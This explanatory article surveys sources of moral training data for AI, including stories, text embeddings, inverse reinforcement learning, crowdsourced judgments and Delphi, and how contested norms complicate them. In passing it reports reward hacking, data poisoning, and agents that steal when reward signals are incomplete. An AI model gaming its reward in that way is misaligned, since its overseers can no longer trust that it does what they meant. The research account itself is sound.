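# Sources of moral training data for machines where social norms are contested

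## What is moral training data, and when is a norm contested?

Machine ethics is the study of how to make artificial systems take moral considerations into account when they make decisions. A program that recommends a treatment, removes a photograph or passes on a message makes choices that people can judge as right or wrong, whether or not its builders considered that. Moral training data is any record from which a system learns which actions to treat as right, wrong or permissible. The easiest kind to obtain is culturally produced data, which consists of the stories, posts, recorded behaviour and everyday verdicts on other people's conduct that a society already produces. Using this data becomes a problem when members of the society dispute the rules it reflects, or never had a chance to refuse them.

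*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) uses "machine ethics" more narrowly, to mean equipping a machine with explicit moral reasoning. It uses "value alignment" for seeking acceptable behaviour indirectly, mostly by learning from human feedback. Both approaches need moral data, so the wider sense of "machine ethics" is more useful for comparing sources of that data.

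Baum and Slavkovik also break a machine's moral decision into stages, using the example of a content-moderation agent faced with the wartime photograph known as "Napalm Girl". The agent first collects the morally relevant facts about each option: the picture shows a naked child, it documents the horror of war, and its subject is still alive. It then sorts the options into permissible and impermissible, and picks a permissible one. Somebody has to supply the list of relevant facts and the weight of each.

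### Rules given and standards learned

Machines have traditionally been given moral standards in two ways. In a top-down approach, the builder writes rules and the machine applies them. In a bottom-up approach, the machine infers standards from examples, behaviour or feedback, without anyone stating a principle. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) treats these as the two ends of a continuum, with hybrid approaches in between.

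Regulators can read written rules, but such rules are hard to write. To apply "Do not harm a human being", a builder has to define harm for a machine that may find itself in any situation. Rules can also conflict, as in an Isaac Asimov story where a robot is stuck between two of its laws while its human colleagues are in danger. Learning avoids some of these problems because a system can pick up preferences that people hold but could never spell out. The main current technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. According to Tennant and colleagues, learning needs a lot of data and offers no guarantees. A system may find ways to score well without doing what its builders meant, and a hostile party can insert bad examples into the data. They favour combining rules with learning, for example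 in an agent that learns by trial and error but earns extra reward for acting in line with a stated moral principle.

These labels describe how a standard gets into a machine, but not whose standard it is, a question Tennant and colleagues expressly set aside. A written rule may come from a parliament or from a single engineer. Baum and Slavkovik argue that learning from a crowd does not settle the question either, because a builder must still decide whose judgments count (standing), how to elicit them, and what rule to use to combine them into one decision (aggregation). Each of these is a moral choice, even if it looks technical.

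### How a language model acquires moral dispositions

Each stage of a large language model's training can shape its moral judgments or behaviour. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, and it picks up moral distinctions in the process. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined how 14 models represent five kinds of moral concern that psychologists distinguish: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal activity over short scenarios about it and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. The resulting directions also picked out Reddit posts that human readers had labelled with the same concerns. This structure emerged in pretraining, and later training changed parts of it. Shifting a model's activity along a direction changed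 its moral answers predictably. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining text about AI systems. More favourable text produced better-behaved models, and the difference persisted through later training.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers, followed by preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models through both steps with 550 questions on matters such as immigration and abortion. The values the models expressed changed mostly during supervised fine-tuning. When one small model was fine-tuned on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, coming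 close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. The same model became more supportive of immigration when fine-tuned on a synthetic set of instructions instead. The neutrality in the first case probably came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the chatbot's side of the conversations, rather than from the human users. Preference optimisation on common datasets changed little afterwards, since the better and worse answers tended to express the same values. The study did not cover pretraining, so it is not evidence that pretraining leaves values unchanged.

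A model does not always reproduce opinions in the proportions found in its training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built training sets that mixed the majority answers of two opposing demographic groups. They then counted the test questions on which the model sided with either group and calculated the share on which it sided with the first. A model that faithfully copied a training set with 70% of its answers from the first group would score 0.7. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly scored farther from 0.5 than a faithful copy would, under all five training routes. Models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the original mixture. Because the test represents each group only by its majority answer, it cannot show what happens to dissenting views within a group.

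Developers can also write principles down. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), written for its Claude models, favours "good values and judgment over strict rules" and gives reasons for the rules it does contain. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the company uses the text directly in training to produce synthetic examples and rank responses. This is a hybrid in the sense above, because people state the principles and the model learns from examples that express them. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a newer method that pairs each training prompt with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool. The model learns to reason from whatever principles it is given when in use.

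### Kinds of moral data

Seven kinds of record recur in this field. They differ in how people obtain them and in which questions they leave open.

| Kind of data | What the record holds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural texts | What people wrote for purposes of their own: stories, news, forum posts | What those who wrote little or nothing think |
| Observed behaviour | What people did | Whether they did it willingly |
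| Crowd judgments | Many people's verdicts on described cases, usually without discussion | Who the judges were, and whom they speak for |
| Stated preferences | Choices or ratings that people give when asked | Whether they had thought about it, or would act that way |
| Deliberated judgments | Judgments that people give after receiving information and exchanging reasons | What people outside the room would conclude |
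| Idealised judgments | An estimate of what a person would judge without certain errors, such as ignorance or bias | Who decides what counts as an error |
| Principles | General rules or values in writing | How to apply them to a case, and who had a say in them |

Types of moral training data can overlap. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, which produces both a cultural text and a crowd judgment. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses 22,451 of these posts from the second half of 2024, along with the verdicts and reasons in the comments. Earlier work usually reduced each thread to a single label, taken from the majority or the most popular comment, which hides the difference between a 55–45 split and a 95–5 split. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* keeps the whole distribution of verdicts and gives each dilemma a consensus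 score from 0.5, where the commenters divide evenly, to 1.0, where they all agree.

### What makes a rule a social norm

Much of this material records social norms, and the term needs an exact sense. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri supplies one in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Let *R* be a rule for situations of type *S*, in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. *R* is a social norm in a population *P* if a sufficiently large part of *P* consists of people who each meet two conditions:

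1. Contingency: the person knows that *R* exists and applies to situations of type *S*.
2. Conditional preference: the person prefers to conform to *R* on condition that
   - (a) she believes that enough of *P* conforms to it (empirical expectations), and
   - (b) she believes that enough of *P* expects her to conform (normative expectations), in some cases with a readiness to reward or punish.

The word "conditional" distinguishes social norms from shared habits. People brush their teeth whatever their neighbours do, so brushing is a shared habit rather than a social norm. Someone who waits in line, but would push forward if everyone else did, is following a social norm.

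The population follows the norm when enough of these people believe that the conditions hold and prefer to conform as a result. So a norm can exist without anyone visibly obeying it. Bicchieri's example comes from Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers near starvation, who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help that would have to be repaid. A log of their behaviour would show hardly any reciprocity, although the norm of reciprocity explains why they worked at night.

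A norm can also exist without people approving of it. In Bicchieri's example of the veil, many women may dislike wearing it, but all comply because each believes the others think she ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes a personal normative belief, which is what I think people ought to do, from a normative expectation, which is what I believe others think people ought to do. The two can differ widely. In a survey in Oregon in the early 1970s, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A system trained on the landlords' own views would learn a different rule from one trained on their guesses about others.

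### Varying, contested and unconsented norms

A norm varies between cultures when one group holds it and another does not. To study this variation, *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) uses judgments that speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish gave independently in their own languages. It warns against assuming that people who speak the same language share one moral outlook. If variation were the only problem, a machine could solve much of it by learning which groups hold which norms.

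A contested norm is one that a substantial part of the group it governs rejects, openly or privately. People on both sides live in the same place, so location can't be used to tell them apart. Researchers have rough ways to measure the disagreement. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses Social-Chem-101, a collection of everyday moral rules labeled by how widely people agree with each, and counts a rule as contested if its label is "controversial" or lower. This threshold groups rules that split opinion with rules that almost nobody holds, which are hardly norms of the group. The consensus score in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* avoids this problem, but a score of 0.55 doesn't show whether dissent is spread evenly or concentrated among the people the norm burdens.

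An unconsented norm binds people who had no real opportunity to accept, refuse or change it. The test is whether a person could have refused without unbearable consequences, or had some part in changing the rule. Requiring a formal vote would be too strict, because every social norm would fail. Norms grow out of many people's dealings with one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, and nobody can amend one as a legislature amends a law. Unconsented norms are often contested too, but a norm can be one without the other. Members of a walking club may quarrel bitterly over a rule that they voted on and can escape by leaving. A girl who grows up where daughters do not inherit may come to approve of a rule she never had the chance to refuse. A ballot would reveal the club's quarrel but not the girl's lack of choice.

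### Knowing a norm and adopting it

Suppose a system has learned that husbands in a certain town hear medical news first. It knows the norm and can use it to predict what a family will do, or to warn a new nurse what relatives will ask for. If it treats the custom as settling who should get the news, it has also adopted the norm as a standard for its own action. Bicchieri's definition makes the same distinction, since knowing that a rule exists is one condition and preferring to conform is another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* likewise distinguishes representing a norm from following it and from enforcing it. A machine would be enforcing this norm if it scolded a wife for asking about her own result.

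The same records can be used to train a model to report what people in a community do or to do it itself, depending on the training objective. "Most people here think this is wrong" is a descriptive claim about what people believe, while "this is wrong" is a normative claim about what ought to be done. Delphi, a model trained on crowdsourced moral judgments, gave verdicts in the normative form. Whether a descriptive claim can ever support a normative one is a separate question. Even an assistant that refuses to adopt a norm has reason to know about it. If it had never heard of the husband-first custom, it might call the house, reach the husband and accidentally reveal the result to him.

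### The clinic example

The following case is invented, and its numbers do not come from any real place. An AI assistant at a clinic has a married woman's test result and must decide whether to give it to her husband before giving it to her, as is the local custom.

The community has 500 women and 500 men. Families follow the husband-first norm in 90% of cases. In an anonymous ballot, 60% of the men and 30% of the women approve of it. If everyone votes, that is 300 men and 150 women, or 450 of the 1,000 people. Men write 85% of the local texts.

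## How can a machine learn moral standards from stories, texts and behaviour?

In 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at Georgia Tech, proposed that machines could learn right and wrong from stories. Their paper, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, starts from the premise that programmers cannot list every action by which a machine might harm someone. The machine therefore has to learn values, and a culture's stories contain values that its members hold without stating them. "We don't have a user manual for human culture," Riedl said in Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, but people have shown their beliefs in what they write. Other researchers have looked for unstated values in the statistics of ordinary text and in what people do when someone else needs help.

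### Quixote: from stories to rewards

Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions in a simulated world and gradually settles on the behaviour that earns the most points. Somebody has to write the reward function, the rule that awards the points, and a careless rule produces bad behaviour. For example, if a robot earns points only for bringing medicine home quickly, it can earn the most by robbing the pharmacy.

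*Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) and *Learning from Stories* (Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl) describe how Quixote derives a reward function from stories.

1. People write short, literal stories about one task. The program groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards sentences that fit no group.
2. By comparing the stories, the program builds a plot graph. The graph holds the events, the order in which some of them must happen, and the pairs that never occur in the same story.
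3. The program unrolls the graph into a trajectory tree, in which every path from the root to the end is one acceptable story. The agent keeps track of its place in the tree. Without that record it could collect points forever by walking in and out of the same door.
4. The designer, or a language-processing program, matches each event to an action that the agent can take. An action that moves the story forward earns *b* × *f*, where *b* is a base reward and *f* is the fraction of the stories that contain the event. Any other step costs one point.
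5. The agent practises until it finds the highest-scoring way through its world.

The researchers tried this in Pharmacy World, a simple grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring home strong drugs if possible and weak ones otherwise. Strong drugs required money and a prescription, and the medical examination failed a quarter of the time. The agent could also steal what it needed. For this test the researchers built the plot graph by hand instead of crowdsourcing it. The graph generated 213 stories and a tree of 827 nodes. The researchers set *b* at 10.

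After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money at the bank, bought the strong drugs and went home. If the clinic examination failed, it tried the doctor's office after the bank. If that failed too, it bought the weak drugs. It did not steal, and each route matched one of the acceptable stories.

However, the agent had not learned a rule against theft. Buying takes two steps, asking for the item and then paying, while stealing takes one. If buying appears in every story, asking and paying earns −1 + 10 = 9 points at the counter, against −1 for stealing. Harrison and colleagues deleted single events from the tree to simulate a program that fails to match a sentence to an action. With the buying event gone, asking and paying scored −2 and stealing still scored −1, so the agent stole. It also stole when they deleted the withdrawal of money. When word-matching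 software confused "buy strong drugs" with picking them up, the agent stole unless the reward for paying was high enough to cover the extra step. In remarks reproduced in a forum post, *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl agreed that Quixote has not learned "do not steal" and "simply prefers to not steal".

Harrison and colleagues also showed 83 people replays of different agents and asked which looked more humanlike. In 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for bringing drugs home, viewers picked Quixote's agent 74 times and the other 20 times, with 14 ties. An agent modelled on real players won 42 of its 91 comparisons with Quixote's agent and lost 14. The real players had kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else, whereas Quixote's agent fitted in a trip to the bank when that was quicker. Because people can behave badly, judgements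 of how humanlike the agents looked don't show which behaved more morally.

A second experiment, in *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), illustrates this problem. It used 60 stories about a bank robbery, written by paid online workers, with John as the robber and Sally as the teller. When the agent earned points only if John left with the money, he walked in, emptied the register and left without dealing with anyone. When the rewards came from the stories instead, the characters acted out the kind of robbery the workers had described. According to a Georgia Tech press release, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Quixote earns rewards for acting like a story's protagonist rather than its antagonist, but the protagonist in these stories is a robber. Quixote's only measure of good and bad is the events in its stories, so the procedure that produced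 an honest customer also produced a bank robber.

### Moral scores from the position of a phrase

Stories written to order are scarce, and *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) pointed out that they may lack the detail that a task such as driving requires. Ordinary text is much easier to find. A language model turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that act as coordinates. Phrases that people use in similar ways end up near each other. If people write about lying and stealing in similar terms, and about helping in different ones, the embeddings for lying and stealing should be closer to each other than to the one for helping.

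The Moral Choice Machine, which researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt introduced in 2019, used a simple form of this idea. It compared the position of a question such as "Should I lie?" with those of stock answers. The score was the question's similarity to a "yes" answer minus its similarity to a "no" answer.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, replaced the stock answers with a single direction in the embedding space of BERT, an early language model trained mainly on English books and Wikipedia. They put positive, neutral and negative verbs into questions and computed the embeddings. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a cloud of points spreads out most. They called this line, **m**, the "moral direction". The score of a new phrase with embedding **u** is the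 product **u** · **m**, which measures how far along the line the phrase lies. Dividing by the largest absolute score puts "killing people" at −1 and keeps every other phrase between −1 and 1.

To check the scores, the researchers asked 29 students and 234 online workers to answer the same moral questions with yes or no. They rescaled the answers so that unanimous approval gave 1, unanimous disapproval −1, and an even split 0. The correlation with BERT's scores was 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online workers, so the scores account for roughly three-fifths of the variation in people's answers.

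| Phrase | BERT's score | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The method handles some changes of context. For example, it scores "killing time" very differently from "killing people". It does worse on questions that divide people. The students split evenly on eating meat and about 90% of the online workers accepted it, but BERT scored it close to stealing. The online workers split evenly on guns for self-defence, while BERT's score matched the students' disapproval. A high overall correlation can hide such cases, because most of the agreement comes from acts that nearly everyone praises or condemns.

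A single scale also has no separate score for contested acts. Zero can mean that half the people approve and half object, or that an act has no moral importance, and a machine that reads only the score cannot distinguish the two cases.

The result also depended on the researchers' choice of starting verbs, which they based on results from the earlier work. When they drew verbs at random, the correlation with human answers fell to a moderate level or disappeared, depending on the set. So the direction was present in BERT, but to find it, the researchers had to know already which verbs most readers would call good or bad.

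Schramowski and colleagues used the direction to reduce toxic text from GPT-2, another early language model. As GPT-2 wrote a sentence, their program scored the possible continuations and removed those below a threshold. On a standard set of test prompts, the share that led to at least one highly toxic continuation fell from 9.82% to 1.17%. They also used the direction to compare paired statements, such as one about shooting at a paper target and one about shooting at a person, and it gave the correct answer about which was more acceptable in 84% of 966 pairs. They warned against using the model for moral advice, because its scores reflect an unknown group of writers and "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong". In the terms set out earlier, the score supports only a descriptive claim about whoever wrote the text.

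### Inferring values from conduct

What people write may differ from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with their behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds the behaviour that maximises it. If a man repeatedly walks an extra mile to avoid a toll bridge, his route suggests that he minds the toll more than the walk.

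Behaviour alone never determines the reward function. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes all actions equally good, so it is compatible with any behaviour. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning narrows the choice by assuming that people take better paths more often, but not always. In its simplest form, the probability of a path τ is proportional to exp(*R*(τ)), where *R*(τ) is the total reward along the path. The program starts with a reward function, computes how an agent would behave under it, compares this with the recorded human behaviour, and adjusts the function until the two are close.

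Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, used this version to test whether an agent could learn the values of a particular cultural group. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Earlier research had described Latino Americans as more collectivist, so the team expected the Latino participants to help more.

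Participants played a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooking video game. Each player controlled a chef who needed three onions for a soup and earned 10 points for every soup delivered within a 60-second round. A computer-controlled chef worked in the kitchen next door, where the onions were much further from the stove. The player could help the other chef by placing an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this took time that the player could have spent making soup.

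In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers then extracted 2,958 recordings of what a player did after picking up an onion. In 476 of them, the player passed the onion to the other chef. If players had faced only two possible paths, sharing and cooking, the formula above would make the reward for cooking higher than the reward for sharing by ln(2,482/476), or about 1.65. The actual program handled many possible paths and learned a reward from 18 numbers describing the state of the game, including the player's position and whether an onion lay on the bridge.

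The team trained one agent on each group's recordings and measured the reward each learned for sharing relative to cooking. This relative reward was higher for the agent trained on Latino players' conduct. Both agents fell between one trained only on sharing and one trained only on cooking. The same agent ranked higher in six new kitchen layouts, some of which made sharing easier and some harder, which is evidence that the learned reward carries over to slightly different situations. This test compared only the two agents, so it does not establish that people from either group would behave as their agent did in the new kitchens.

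It is less clear how well the result captures a culture's values. The gap of 0.10 onions between the groups was small compared with the standard deviations within them, which were 0.28 and 0.21. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Men shared more than women, and according to the study this difference was twice the one between the cultural groups. If the researchers had trained one agent on men and another on women, they could have reported two gendered value systems on the same evidence. Each agent learned its group's average, which represents neither the generous players nor those who kept every onion.

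Circumstances also changed people's conduct. In the second round, participants moved to the harder kitchen, where the computer-controlled chef gave onions to some but not others. Those who had received help shared about twice as much afterwards. An agent trained on their third round would presumably have inferred different values from the same people. The low-cost ethics paper cites a related criticism by Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017): inverse reinforcement learning alone cannot infer norms that depend on what happened earlier, unless the description of each situation includes that history. The duty to return a favour is one such norm. Quixote's trajectory tree stores history, but only for the steps its stories mention.

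Conduct can also mislead as a sign of values, because people comply with norms they dislike. In the clinic example, families tell the husband first in nine cases out of ten. The two-path formula therefore gives the custom an advantage of ln 9, about 2.2, even if many of the wives go along with it only to avoid a quarrel.

### Whose culture does the machine learn?

The people who built these systems were mainly attracted by the prospect of learning from a particular society. Oliveira and colleagues argue that a universal moral code for machines is difficult or impossible to write, because cultures define morality differently. A child learns the values of the community it grows up in, and they think a machine should do the same, which would also let it keep learning as those values changed. Riedl similarly said, at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Use of Machine Learning for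 Privacy Ethics*, that different cultures will need different agents.

Learning from local behaviour helps a machine avoid imposing one country's manners on another. A machine that learned how people queue, greet one another and pay would cause less friction than one built around its programmers' habits. This approach is less useful where people within a society disagree.

A 2016 article in Slate challenged computer scientist Stuart Russell's suggestion that machines could approximate human values by observing people and their cultural products. It raised the question of whether a machine could learn about American race relations from *The Birth of a Nation*, the silent film that glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. It also cast doubt on whether supporters of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders shared enough values for a machine to learn from both. Better algorithms could not solve this problem, according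 to the article, because the open question was which humans should have the power to make machines obey their values.

The article quotes a partial answer from Russell, that machines should lean towards doing nothing where values conflict. This works for a household robot unsure whether to throw away a letter, but not for the clinic's assistant, because keeping a test result from both spouses could delay the woman's treatment.

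Riedl did not answer the Slate article directly, but he had already faced the same worry in interviews about Quixote. In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), the presenter pointed out that television is full of shooting. Riedl replied that learning systems pick out the most common patterns, and that only a small minority of a society's stories have anti-heroes. Villains also tend to suffer for what they do, so a machine could learn that their conduct ends badly.

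Both replies depend on bad examples being rare or clearly marked as bad. But Slate calls *The Birth of a Nation* canonical, and its Klansmen are heroes who do not come to a bad end, so a system that copied protagonists would copy them.

Riedl resisted the obvious remedy of filtering the stories. He told Vice that he was "very uncomfortable with curation", because a curator claims to know better than all of society what is right. He wanted the system to learn from every available story from a culture, from the Bible and fables to science fiction, so that it could find the average behaviour. He did speak of "curated corpora" at the National Academies workshop, but he meant collections of stories about the same topic, which a program needs to identify which events recur and in what order. Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist whom Vice also interviewed, thought that moral filtering was unavoidable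 because developers make judgments at every stage.

Quixote's tests support Moreno. The researchers wrote the plot of the pharmacy stories themselves and told the writers of the robbery stories which characters to use. Riedl also said on Science Friday that people asked for a simple story tend to describe what *should* happen, which makes such stories closer to instructions than to a culture's literature. When the presenter suggested that he was putting his own ethics into the robot, Riedl answered that the values would come from "whomever we choose to tell the stories". Choosing the storytellers means deciding whose values count. A vast unfiltered library was supposed to make that decision unnecessary, but neither test used one.

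More data would not remove the difficulty either, because learning from frequency can reduce the influence of a reasonable objection just as it does that of an eccentric story. Suppose Quixote learned from stories about test results in the clinic's town, and that the stories matched local practice. "The husband hears first" would appear in 90% of them and earn 9 points at a base reward of 10, while "the wife hears first" would earn 1. In the ballot, 350 of the 500 women did not approve of the norm, but their views would not affect either reward. Adding more of the town's writing would mostly add men's accounts, since men write 85% of it.

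### What has replaced these systems

Riedl's group continued its work on stories with *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), which treated story-based norms as a prior, a starting assumption that an agent brings to new tasks, and *Story Shaping* (2023), which removed the need for many stories about one task. *Story Shaping* extracts a network of simple facts about the world of an example story and rewards the agent for making its own surroundings resemble that network.

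Large language models have since replaced most of these methods. They are pretrained on novels, news and forum arguments together, and nobody has to draw a plot graph or match sentences to actions. Researchers still look for moral directions inside these models. Yu and colleagues looked for a separate direction for each kind of moral concern, rather than the single direction Schramowski's group had looked for.

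Like inverse reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback infers a reward from human choices, but people make those choices on request instead of in the course of their lives. Pretraining on huge collections of text comes fairly close to Riedl's wish to include everything. Developers still act as the curators he wanted to avoid, though, because they select the sample answers, the comparisons and any written principles that shape the model after pretraining.

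Another approach is to collect people's explicit judgments of described actions, rather than stories or examples of behaviour, and train a model to reproduce them, as with Delphi.

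## What did training a model on crowdsourced moral judgments show?

Delphi is a language model that returns a moral verdict on almost any action a user types in. For example, it answers "Ignoring a phone call from my friend" with "It is rude". The Allen Institute for AI put it online in 2021, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) described in *Delphi* how they built it. They believed that a machine could not pick up correct norms from web text alone and needed "a detailed moral textbook" of people's judgments on particular cases. In 2025, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues reported further tests and made more modest claims in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

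### The Commonsense Norm Bank

The textbook is called the Commonsense Norm Bank. The 2021 version combined five existing collections.

| Source | Material | Where the verdicts came from |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 104,000 everyday situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short stories | Online workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that running the blender at 5am is rude |
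| ETHICS | Short first-person scenarios, chosen to avoid divisive issues | Workers' labels |
| Moral Stories | Seven-sentence stories | Workers received a rule and wrote one action that kept it and one that broke it |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts | Workers' ratings, with offensive or lewd posts counted as bad |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions from r/AmItheAsshole | Workers picked the less ethical action |

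The resulting dataset has 1,670,620 examples but fewer separate human judgments, because the researchers used programs to create variations. The programs turned statements into questions, attached background to actions, varied grammar and punctuation, and reversed rules. For example, they reversed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to make "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". About 1.5 million of the examples come from Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules.

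The data came from a narrow group of people. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that r/AmItheAsshole supplied all or much of the material for three of the five sources. All five relied on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The workers were overwhelmingly white and American in the original papers that reported their demographics. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that the judgments focus mainly on "English-speaking cultures of the United States in the 21st century". They also presented the collection as a response to moral diversity because it accepted judgments from people of any age, gender or background, but accepting everyone does not ensure that people of every background take part.

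### Three question formats and one training objective

The examples come in three formats:

- Free-form questions (1,164,810 examples) describe an action. The answer has a category (good, bad or discretionary) and a few words of text. "Discretionary" means that the choice is up to the individual.
- Yes/no questions (477,514 examples) state a moral opinion, such as "women cannot be scientists". The model has to predict whether society in general agrees.
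- Relative questions (28,296 examples) give two actions and ask which is more acceptable.

The researchers started with UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5 that had been further trained on common-sense questions. They chose it because moral verdicts often depend on physical facts. A model cannot recognise that it is wrong to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin unless it has learned that sockets are dangerous. They then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank for up to 400,000 updates.

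Talat and colleagues give the quantity that this kind of training typically minimises:

−Σ log *p*(*j*ₙ | *s*ₙ)

Here *s*ₙ is the description of situation *n*, *j*ₙ is the judgment recorded for it, and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to that judgment. The model does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 60 of 100 annotators call an act wrong and 40 call it okay, the ideal model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6. A user who sees only the most probable answer, "It's wrong", doesn't learn that 40 annotators disagreed.

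### What the accuracy figure measures

The 2021 paper's main result was 92.1% accuracy for Delphi, against 52.3% for GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI. Accuracy here means agreement with online workers. For the 92.1%, Jiang and colleagues asked three workers to judge whether each of Delphi's written answers was plausible, and took the majority vote. The 52.3% comes from a different test, in which GPT-3 chose a category without seeing any examples. When both models take the same test and GPT-3 sees 30 examples first, Delphi still scores higher, but its lead on written answers is much smaller.

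| Test | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form, three categories | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| Free-form, good and discretionary merged | 94.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Free-form text, rated by workers | 92.1% | 83.9% | – |
| Yes/no text, rated by workers | 95.1% | 81.6% | – |
| Relative | 77.8% | 52.6% | 51.8% |

Merging the good and discretionary categories raises Delphi's score by 14 points. The researchers merged them because the boundary is often unclear, as with eating apples. For a contested norm, however, praising people who follow it differs greatly from leaving the choice to them, and the merged score does not measure that difference.

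The researchers also collected 2,160 harder questions from early users and online workers. On these, workers accepted 80.6% of Delphi's written answers and 75.8% of GPT-3's. The team built the answer key from Delphi's own answers, correcting those that workers had rejected, which may have favoured Delphi.

In the 2025 paper, Delphi matched workers' labels 92.8% of the time, while GPT-4, released in 2023, matched them 79.5% of the time without seeing any examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not make a language model fully able to predict human moral judgment. GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% once it saw examples, so some of the gap probably reflects unfamiliarity with how the workers used their labels. Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training data, or roughly 1,400 examples, and the rest of the Norm Bank added about six points.

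Delphi was good at adjusting its verdict when the details changed. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations that added context to simple actions. Delphi's verdicts moved in the same direction as people's in every case, and the size of the shift matched in 74.5%. Training examples with context contributed to this ability. A training set that included some of them gave 89.7% accuracy, while a set of bare actions seven times as large gave 87.1%.

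### What users found, and how the team responded

The researchers had already reported some errors in 2021. For example, Delphi called running a blender rude at 3pm as well as at 3am, and it misjudged "stealing" in sports where the rules allow it.

Users of Delphi's public website found worse errors. The queries it got wrong included "black people walking towards you at night" and "mass genocide for greater good". In a 2021 headline, TechRadar accused it of justifying the sacrifice of colonists to create a biological weapon "if it creates jobs". In the bear example, Delphi was right to change its verdict because of a good purpose. The same sensitivity to stated purposes probably explains why it could excuse an atrocity when a pleasant phrase was added. Jiang and colleagues note that the Norm Bank had few examples of such trade-offs. People who post on advice forums seldom ask whether genocide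 is acceptable, so a record of everyday disputes contains little about the most widely shared prohibitions.

By the time Talat and colleagues wrote, the website carried a warning that the answers should not serve as advice for humans. It also no longer offered comparisons between two actions.

Jiang and colleagues measured Delphi's social bias by pairing 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. They counted any disagreement with the resulting 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", as evidence of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. The rate was about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers wrote "should have the right" instead of "have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. They concluded that the model had learned people's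 aspirations as well as the world's injustices. A low rate of disagreement with these formal statements does not rule out prejudice in everyday situations, and users had found racial prejudice in Delphi's response to one.

The team tried two repairs. For Delphi+, they filled gaps in the training data with 78,131 queries from the website, many about race, gender and other identities. They again relied on online workers for the moral judgments. At least three workers reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. Training on these corrections as well as the Norm Bank lowered the failure rates to 0.7% and 0.1%.

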